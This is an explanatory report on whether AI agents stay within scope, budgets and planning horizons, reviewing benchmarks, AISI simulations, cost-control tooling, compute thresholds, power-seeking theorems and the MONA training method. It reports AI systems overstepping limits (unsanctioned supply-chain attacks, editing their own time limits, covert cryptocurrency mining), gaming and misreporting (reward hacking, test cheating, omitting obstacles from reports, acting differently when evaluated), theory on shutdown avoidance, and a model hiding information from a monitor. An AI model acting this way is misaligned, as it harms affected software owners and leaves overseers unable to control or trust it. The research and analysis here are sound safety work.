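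Anthropic was able to increase its models' adherence to boundaries along with their capability. When Caldwell and colleagues allowed every action, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal 10 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its adherence was also 35.6 points higher, and the 95% confidence intervals for adherence (57.2% to 81.7% for Opus and 21.7% to 47.8% for Sonnet) don't overlap.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. Across all eight, the correlation between capability and adherence is about −0.7, but it shrinks to about −0.2 without the two weakest models, which have the highest adherence. A weak model may stay in scope because it never finds a way to leave it. Trinity reached the goal in 12.2% of unrestricted runs and 4.4% of restricted ones, a drop of about two thirds. Opus's rate fell by almost nine tenths, from 81.1% to 9.4%. By this measure Opus showed more restraint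 than Trinity despite its lower adherence, although Trinity's successes are too few for a precise comparison.

Across their 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between the completion rate and the rate of exceeding authority. This is a weak test of whether capability matters, though, because three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks.

The strongest evidence on the pessimists' side comes from AISI. After models attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations, including a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would do the same. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action had any real effect. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such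 activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one against targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then changed the prompt to limit the scope explicitly to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet, so unclear instructions about scope can't explain all of the failures.

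GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission protects the user only if someone who knows the scope answers.

These numbers count only completed attacks, so they reflect a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. The two models differ greatly in skill. On a hardened simulated network that AISI described in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore come from a greater ability to finish attacks. This makes the figures weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more willing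 to leave its scope, although the rise matters to the owner of the attacked software either way.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation might hold back because it suspects a test, or go further because it thinks nothing is real.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its alignment evaluations overall show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can respect more restrictions on average and still do worse in one kind of situation, and AISI modelled its scenarios on incidents in which models had already failed. OpenAI is also testing its own product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a note added six days after release, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

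OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. It said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision shows that a developer can consider a scope problem serious enough to cancel a release. It is weak evidence of a trend, because OpenAI compared the model with its own goals, not with GPT-6 Astra.

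GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially agentic ones. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The model was more capable but had roughly the same alignment scores, which supports neither side. A more pessimistic reading comes from thezvi, who argues that evaluations become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

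The evidence so far suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability to keep models within scope. It also suggests that a violation by a stronger model can do more damage, because the model is more likely to finish what it starts. It doesn't show that capability itself makes models worse at staying within scope.

To settle the question, researchers would have to separate restraint from ability. They could run several generations of one developer's models on the same tasks in the same harness, where each task has a permitted route and a forbidden route that even the weakest model can complete. Among the runs in which the agent found the forbidden route, they would measure how often it took that route. If that share rose from one generation to the next, the pessimists would be right about scope. The researchers should repeat the test with the scope stated and unstated, since a model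 could get better at following a stated scope but worse at inferring an unstated one.

This would take far more data than the existing benchmarks have. Telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate requires nearly 700 independent runs per model, by the usual statistical standards. Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for having many tasks. With 180 restricted runs on 30 tasks, the confidence interval for Opus's adherence is still almost 25 percentage points wide.

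The test would also have to be realistic enough that models don't recognize it as a test, because otherwise it may measure how they behave when they think someone is checking. Records of real work avoid this problem, and developers can search them on a very large scale. After its own incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe as the four it knew about. Signs of internet access are easy to define, but in ordinary work nobody has written down the full scope in advance. Somebody would have to reconstruct it for each run, and ScopeBench's experts often disagreed even when they had a written scope.

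## Whether budgets of compute, money and time hold

Overruns happen even though a budget should be the easiest of the five limits to keep. Unlike a written scope, a limit of 50 dollars needs no interpretation. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that deployed a research system of four agents in late 2025 without a spending cap or a stopping condition. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a bill for 47,000 dollars.

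### How a cap on one run works

The safest way to cap spending is to reserve the most each model call could cost before making it. Suppose the storage agent has $1 left of its $50 budget, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. The next call sends 100,000 tokens and allows a reply of at most 8,000, so the harness reserves $0.50 + $0.20 = $0.70. If the reply is only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.55 and the harness returns the other $0.15 to the balance. That leaves $0.45, so the harness refuses a second call of the same size.

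Many tools skip the reservation and check the balance after each call, when the true cost is available. But Ye and Tan point out that the provider reports a call's total usage only once the call is over. A check at that point can't stop the call that exceeds the budget, though it can block the next one.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested spending controls on an agent that keeps retrying a failed step, with a cap of 2 cents. Two tools that checked the cost after each call went over the cap in all 30 runs. So did three tools that limit the number of steps or turns, which developers often use as a substitute for a spending cap. Khan's own program, which reserves the money before each call, never went over. These runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so 30 runs are little better evidence than one. Khan's program also never exceeded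 the cap in a further 160 runs at four levels of randomness, which are stronger evidence.

Reserving money leaves some of the budget unused. Khan's default estimate is deliberately high, and on average it set aside about six times what a call actually cost. In one trial, an agent had 5 cents for 40 tasks, and the program allowed 22 and refused the other 18 with about a cent unspent. Exact token counts bring the estimate close to the real cost, but fetching them adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

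The calculation also needs a maximum length for the reply, but reasoning models can generate more billed text than that maximum. They write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which the provider bills for, and according to Khan the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover it. Khan puts this hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. In the example above, the top of that range would add 2.50 dollars to the cost of a 2,000-token reply, when the agent had only one dollar left. Khan recommends using providers' separate settings for limiting reasoning as the main control for such models, with a cap like his as a second layer.

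Every cap of this kind also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and the software could not detect this. Comparing the running total with the actual bill every few calls reduces the overruns.

A limit on running time, such as six hours, needs no estimate to enforce, because the operating system can stop the agent when the time is up. But the agent can leave things unfinished, such as a nightly backup that it paused and hasn't resumed. A machine that it rented also keeps running, and charging, after the agent has stopped. The harness therefore has to warn the agent early enough to finish properly, and keep track of whatever the agent started.

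### Sharing one budget among several agents

An agent that delegates can exceed a poorly implemented spending cap within seconds. If the storage agent starts ten sub-agents, and each checks the shared balance before it spends, all ten may check at the same moment and find 50 dollars. Each then does 50 dollars' worth of work, and together they spend 500. Every check was correct when it was made, but the delay between checking the balance and deducting from it let all ten spend the same 50 dollars.

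Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents working at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents and the shared cap was 0.06 cents, so the budget covered two calls but not three. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times.

| How the sub-agents share the budget | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no reservation | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
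| Shared balance, with reservations made one at a time | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The cautious arrangements again left some work undone. The program reserved 31 of the 60 available for each call, so only one sub-agent could run. When Khan split the 60 in advance, each sub-agent had 20, too little to start. As in the retry test, the runs barely varied, so the table demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

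Ye and Tan turn the split into a general rule, which they call a conservation law. If a parent agent has a budget *B* and gives its sub-agents *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub>, then

*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *B*

A sub-agent can divide its own share in the same way, so the total stays within *B* however many layers of delegation there are. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15% and returning unused money to a common pool. The storage agent could keep 5 dollars and give ten sub-agents 4.50 each. If three finish after spending 2 dollars each, they return 7.50 in total, and the storage agent has 12.50 for any that run short.

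Ye and Tan tested the conservation law on a chain of three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and found no violations in 50 trials. But the law covers only what agents receive, and an agent can use more than that. In one trial, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor checks only between actions and can't interrupt a call in progress. The 16,000-token overrun was also larger than a reserve of 10 to 15% of the system's 100,000 tokens. The conservation law therefore has to be combined with reserving budget before each call. In Khan's comparison, Ye and Tan's software also stayed within the 2-cent cap when it refused unaffordable calls in advance.

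A shared balance is safe only if the programmer remembers to make the sub-agents take turns. Khan wrote his program in the programming language Rust to avoid relying on the programmer's memory. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects any code that copies a budget or spends from it after handing it to a sub-agent, so the version that failed 30 times out of 30 does not compile. Most of the projects Khan studied use Python, which has no such check. Even in Rust, the check covers only a single program, so if an agent starts a separate program with its own access key, that program's spending is not counted.

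### What causes overruns

Khan also catalogued overruns reported on GitHub. He searched 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. In most of the others, maintainers admitted that a budget feature was missing or broken, or users asked for one. A second person classified the reports independently and mostly agreed with Khan. Because he searched for failures, the catalogue can show that overruns recur in independently written software, but not how common they are.

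Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 reports. In another 22, the main problem was software that did not show the cost properly. Text that grows with every step accounted for 13, a missing budget feature for 12 and delegation for 11. The two raters agreed only moderately about causes, so these counts are rough.

Most of the individual cases are mundane. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the agent compacted its own conversation in a loop. In another project, the component meant to observe the agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case where they fixed it before at least one user had lost money.

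These cases are ordinary software faults that cost money, and none of them requires an agent that seeks resources. A cap would have limited the loss whatever the cause, which supports the security engineers' view of limits.

A cap may also reduce performance only slightly. Ye and Tan had agents write and revise code for 70 programming problems, once with limits and once with no token cap and twice as many rounds of revision. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That fall could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The cap was 50,000 tokens, far more than the average limited run used, so most of the saving must have come from limiting the rounds and telling the agents how much they had left.

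### Whether agents can manage their own budgets

An outside cap can stop an agent halfway through its work, so it would help if agents could plan their use of resources. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much they will use. The researchers recorded five models working without an enforced budget on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether it could no longer succeed within the budget.

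In every pairing of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. How well a model did the task was only weakly related to how well it made these predictions.

Even so, the predictions were useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also trained a small model to make these predictions on the puzzles. Its accuracy in judging whether the task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

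Time poses an extra problem because a language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its surroundings. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks "for a full" stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and didn't cut them off when the period ended.

| Model (product) | Within 5% of the requested time | Stopped early | Ran over | Typical error |
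|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times |

The instruction set a target, not a maximum, so a small overrun is a mild failure. Still, a firm that relied on the instruction alone could expect at least a third of its runs to finish late. The model mattered much more than the product, since most of the gap between the models remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Fable spent 1.9 times as long and Astra spent 12.1 times as long.

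An agent can also finish on time without making full use of the time it was given. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the period was over. In another 24, it went back over earlier work.

Before they started, the agents usually overestimated their own running time. Lin and colleagues found the opposite error for remaining budgets. The two studies used different models, measured different resources and collected estimates at different points, so no single correction would fix both errors.

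Training can make agents better at staying within a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models to complete tasks under budgets of tokens, tool calls or steps. Each model was told its total and remaining budget at every turn, and the paper compares eleven reward rules. The simplest of the budget-aware rules gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 for everything else, so a model that is about to fail loses nothing by going over budget. A second rule gives −1 for any overrun, so a model that is about to fail does better to stop while it is still within budget. But this rule penalises a 1% overrun as heavily as a 500% one, so a model that has already gone over has no reason to stop. Other rules increase the penalty with the size of the overrun.

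Penalties for overspending substantially improved both compliance with budgets and success within them, including for budgets that the models had not seen in training. The flat −1 penalty generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that rises smoothly after the budget runs out most often produced the most successes within budget. Training with either penalty only makes the model less likely to overspend, so the harness still needs its own cap, though the model should reach it less often.

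### Agents that extend their own resources

A cap works only if the agent can't change it. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper about the results. Sakana's researchers reported that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone stopped it by hand.

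This is weak evidence of a drive to acquire resources. A programmer who gets a timeout error can either speed up the code or raise the limit, and raising the limit is less work. Whatever the explanation, the limit has to be kept where the program can't edit it, as Saltzer and Schroeder required of any guard.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a more troubling case involving ROME, a coding agent that developers linked to Alibaba were training by reinforcement learning. Their cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, which the developers traced to the agent. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either.

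ROME shows an agent using resources for a purpose nobody authorised. It fits Omohundro's argument imperfectly, because he predicts that agents will gather resources that help with their goals, and mining doesn't obviously help with coding tasks. A spending cap might not have caught the mining, since the developers had already set the processors aside for training. A cap limits how much of a resource a system uses, while task scope covers what the system uses it for. The firewall caught the agent because its traffic looked suspicious.

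Agents may also investigate limits that they can't change. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An agent needs some idea of how much time is left if it is to finish its work properly, but knowing this also lets it plan around the limit.

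### Compute thresholds in law

The relevant budget for training is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. None of these laws forbids developers to exceed the threshold. They use computation to decide who has extra duties because developers can calculate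 it before training, when they can't yet measure the model's abilities.

A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If efficiency triples every year, a model just below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations will match one that used about nine times as many two years earlier. The gain in ability is much less than ninefold, since ability grows much more slowly than computation.

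Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Early in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had reached about four times a year.

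| Efficiency gain per year | Starting-year equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after two years | Operations needed after two years for what first took 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 times | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

At the highest of these rates, within two years a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would match one trained in the starting year with more operations than California's threshold.

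Efficiency may also improve at different rates for models of different sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the post-2012 gains they could account for came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, efficiency has risen fastest for the largest models, the ones these thresholds are meant to catch, and estimates from small experiments will understate how quickly the thresholds go out of date.

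The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's law calls for yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. But with efficiency tripling each year, regulators would have to cut a threshold to a ninth of its value every two years to keep it at the same level of ability. The falling threshold would cover more and more developers with smaller budgets. If regulators leave it unchanged, models below it will become steadily more capable.

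Thresholds on training also leave out most of the computation that a model uses when it runs. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of abstract puzzles. It scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used about 172 times as much computation to answer. The benefit depends heavily on the task. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, the longest working time they requested was typically 16 times the shortest. The score was the same for nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose for about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. A cap on each run would limit these gains, but the user sets that cap and can raise it.

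### Cheap actions with large effects

Even a budget that holds restricts only the harms that take a lot of work, such as guessing a password by trying millions of combinations. Deleting a file takes one short command, so if each call costs the storage agent about a cent, its 50 dollars pay for 5,000 deletions. A budget of 1 dollar would still pay for 100, and a single deletion is enough to destroy the firm's credentials. A budget too small for that deletion would also be too small for the agent to list the files in the folder.

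## Whether a short planning horizon prevents long-range plans

A short planning horizon can remove the reason for taking an action whose benefits come a year later. A budget can't prevent such an action if it uses few resources. If the storage agent gave weight only to the next monthly bill, it would gain nothing from hiding a copy of its credentials for later use. Since a harness can't enforce this limit, developers have to train it into the system and then check whether the training worked.

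### Four quantities called "time horizon"

People use "time horizon" for at least four different properties of an AI system.

| Property | Example for the storage agent | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | It works for six hours | The harness, which stops it |
| Task time horizon | It can usually finish jobs that take a skilled person two hours | The model's ability |
| Planning horizon | It gives weight to the next three monthly bills | The objective and the training |
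| Persistence of memory | It keeps notes that next month's run can read | Whoever configures its storage |

A later run of an agent can continue an earlier run's plan only if it finds some record of that plan. Wiping the agent's notes between runs therefore makes long plans harder, but it doesn't rule them out, because the agent could leave instructions for the next run in an ordinary file in the folder.

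METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's task time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

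Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's figures greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that agents can complete.

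None of these figures sets a limit, since a model that can finish a 16-hour task may give no weight to anything that happens after the task ends. But training connects the length of the tasks a model can finish to how far ahead it weighs outcomes. If developers reward a model only for the finished result of a long task, training has to credit the earliest steps for that result, so the model learns to choose those steps for their later effects.

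### How discounting shortens a horizon

Designers usually count a planning horizon in steps, so its length depends on what counts as a step. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes agents that don't plan from agents that plan for a fixed number of steps, for an unspecified number or without end. In its example, a dog that comes for a treat gets the reward immediately if coming counts as one step, but only after many steps if each paw movement counts as one.

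The standard way to shorten a horizon is *discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward by a factor *g* between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A reward that arrives after *n* steps then counts for *g*<sup>*n*</sup> of its value. The weights of all the steps add up to

1 + *g* + *g*<sup>2</sup> + *g*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

and this sum is a rough measure of how many steps matter to the agent, its effective horizon. It is 5 steps for *g* = 0.8, 10 for *g* = 0.9 and 100 for *g* = 0.99.

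Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 5 units after ten steps. At *g* = 0.8, the gain is worth 5 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.54 today, less than the 1 unit it would give up, so the agent declines. At *g* = 0.9, the gain is worth about 1.74, so the agent accepts. The two agents have the same goal and knowledge, and differ only in how much weight they give to later steps.

Gathering resources, such as by renting servers or winning an administrator's trust, often takes effort now and brings benefits later, so instrumental convergence applies less strongly to an agent with a short horizon. It still applies when the benefit comes quickly. If stealing a password would make the storage agent's next step easier, the agent has a reason to steal it even if it looks only two steps ahead.

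Discounting also doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent plans. If the gain in the example were 10 instead of 5, it would be worth 1.07 even at *g* = 0.8, and the agent would make the trade. A hard cutoff, which gives no weight to anything after a set number of steps, prevents this however large the later reward is.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) work out mathematically how an agent's environment can give it reasons to keep its options open. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how often an action is optimal. They define an agent's power in a state roughly as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

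A small example shows why the horizon matters. An agent can either accept permanent shutdown or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay in any of them. Each of these five states has a different reward, and we consider every way of shuffling the rewards among them.

An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time (*g* = 1) ignores the one step it spends in the corridor and compares shutdown with the three rooms. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of the shuffles, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. With a thousand rooms, it would accept shutdown in only one of every 1,001 shuffles. An agent with *g* = 0 compares only the next states, shutdown and the corridor, so it accepts shutdown half the time.

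Turner and colleagues' general theorem for *g* = 1 guarantees that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffles of any reward function, if the agent has other states to end up in. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three quarters for a toy environment similar to the one above. In Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final state and surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open, most reward functions favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

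The theorems are narrower than their titles might suggest. Turner and colleagues also prove results for every value of *g*, but these require the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after another, a condition they call hard to satisfy. They only conjecture that agents with *g* close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The proofs cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe their whole environment. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. Counting every shuffle equally is reasonable for somebody who knows nothing about the reward function, but developers choose reward functions deliberately.

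A short horizon also removes some useful caution. Turner and colleagues expect most optimal agents to avoid breaking a vase in their path, because a broken vase leaves them with fewer options. An agent that considers only the next step lacks this reason to be careful.

### Training each step on its own merits

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method in which an overseer supplies the foresight, so that an agent with a very short planning horizon can still be useful for long tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets *reward hacking* that needs several steps. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

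Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step *i* to maximise the expected value of

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *g* *r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *g*<sup>2</sup> *r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …

An early action therefore earns credit for every later reward it helps to bring about, including rewards from a trick that nobody understands. MONA replaces this sum with

*r*<sup>I</sup><sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>*i*</sub>

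and works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. It receives the immediate reward for that action, *r*<sup>I</sup>.
3. An overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to. This forecast is the approval reward, *r*<sup>A</sup>.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to these two rewards alone. Later rewards do not change the credit.

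The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, because the overseer approves steps that appear useful for one. The storage agent would learn to back up files before deleting them if its overseer thinks backups are a good idea. It would not learn an odd first step that is useful only for making a later trick possible.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and rewards, but not later ones. The present rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

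### What MONA's three experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, using the same rewards for both. In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, because writing an easy test no longer earned credit when the program later passed it.

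The loan experiment tested for hidden messages. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalty by encoding nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an English applicant with the same finances had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and was about the best possible without using nationality.

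The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information. The researchers think this model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that credit from later steps can produce a hidden code, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes models to develop one.

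The last setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so within the 50-step limit, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and agents that considered one step did not.

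*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network trained on this task. After ordinary training, the network blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, it blocked the camera in 0% of runs and did what its designers intended in 99.9%.

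These results show that MONA can prevent the kind of hack it targets. They don't show how well it works on long tasks, because the two experiments with language models had only two steps each and the longer experiment used a toy world. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, for instance, the model could write a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge, because if the storage agent runs a script that deletes ten thousand files, MONA treats the whole script as one step.

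Even when MONA works, it prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players took for a blunder until the game was over. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advise improving monitoring first, and considering MONA when developers can no longer trust themselves to notice bad behaviour.

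Heath's own experiments suggest that an imperfect overseer could make this loss of performance much larger. He replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have learned too little to do the task or block the camera. A longer run might bring the hacking back, so his result doesn't show that learned overseers are safe.

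### How short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour

Setting *g* = 0 in the training code doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |
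| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so it is worthwhile for any *g* above 0.5. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. An agent with *g* = 0 should defect every time, and with a simple learning algorithm it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained with *g* = 0, so it received no credit for the far-sighted choice to cooperate. But learners that had recently cooperated scored higher when the algorithm compared them, so the algorithm copied them, and cooperation often spread through large populations.

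An agent could also fail without any such selection. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again with *g* = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Agents usually repeat their last move, so most of the cooperative moves in the agent's experience followed another cooperative move, which had raised the reward. Q-learning therefore attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

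Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This cut cooperation to nearly the normal level in most of the games, though cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made predictions of readers' clicks more accurate but had also changed readers' interests more.

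These environments are too small to estimate failure rates for language models, but the mechanism doesn't require an unusual training setup. A company that trains several agents step by step and keeps whichever version earns the most over three months is selecting for effects over three months. Judging each version only by its immediate performance would not reliably prevent far-sighted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues' algorithm compared learners on their reward at a single step and still favoured cooperation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step.

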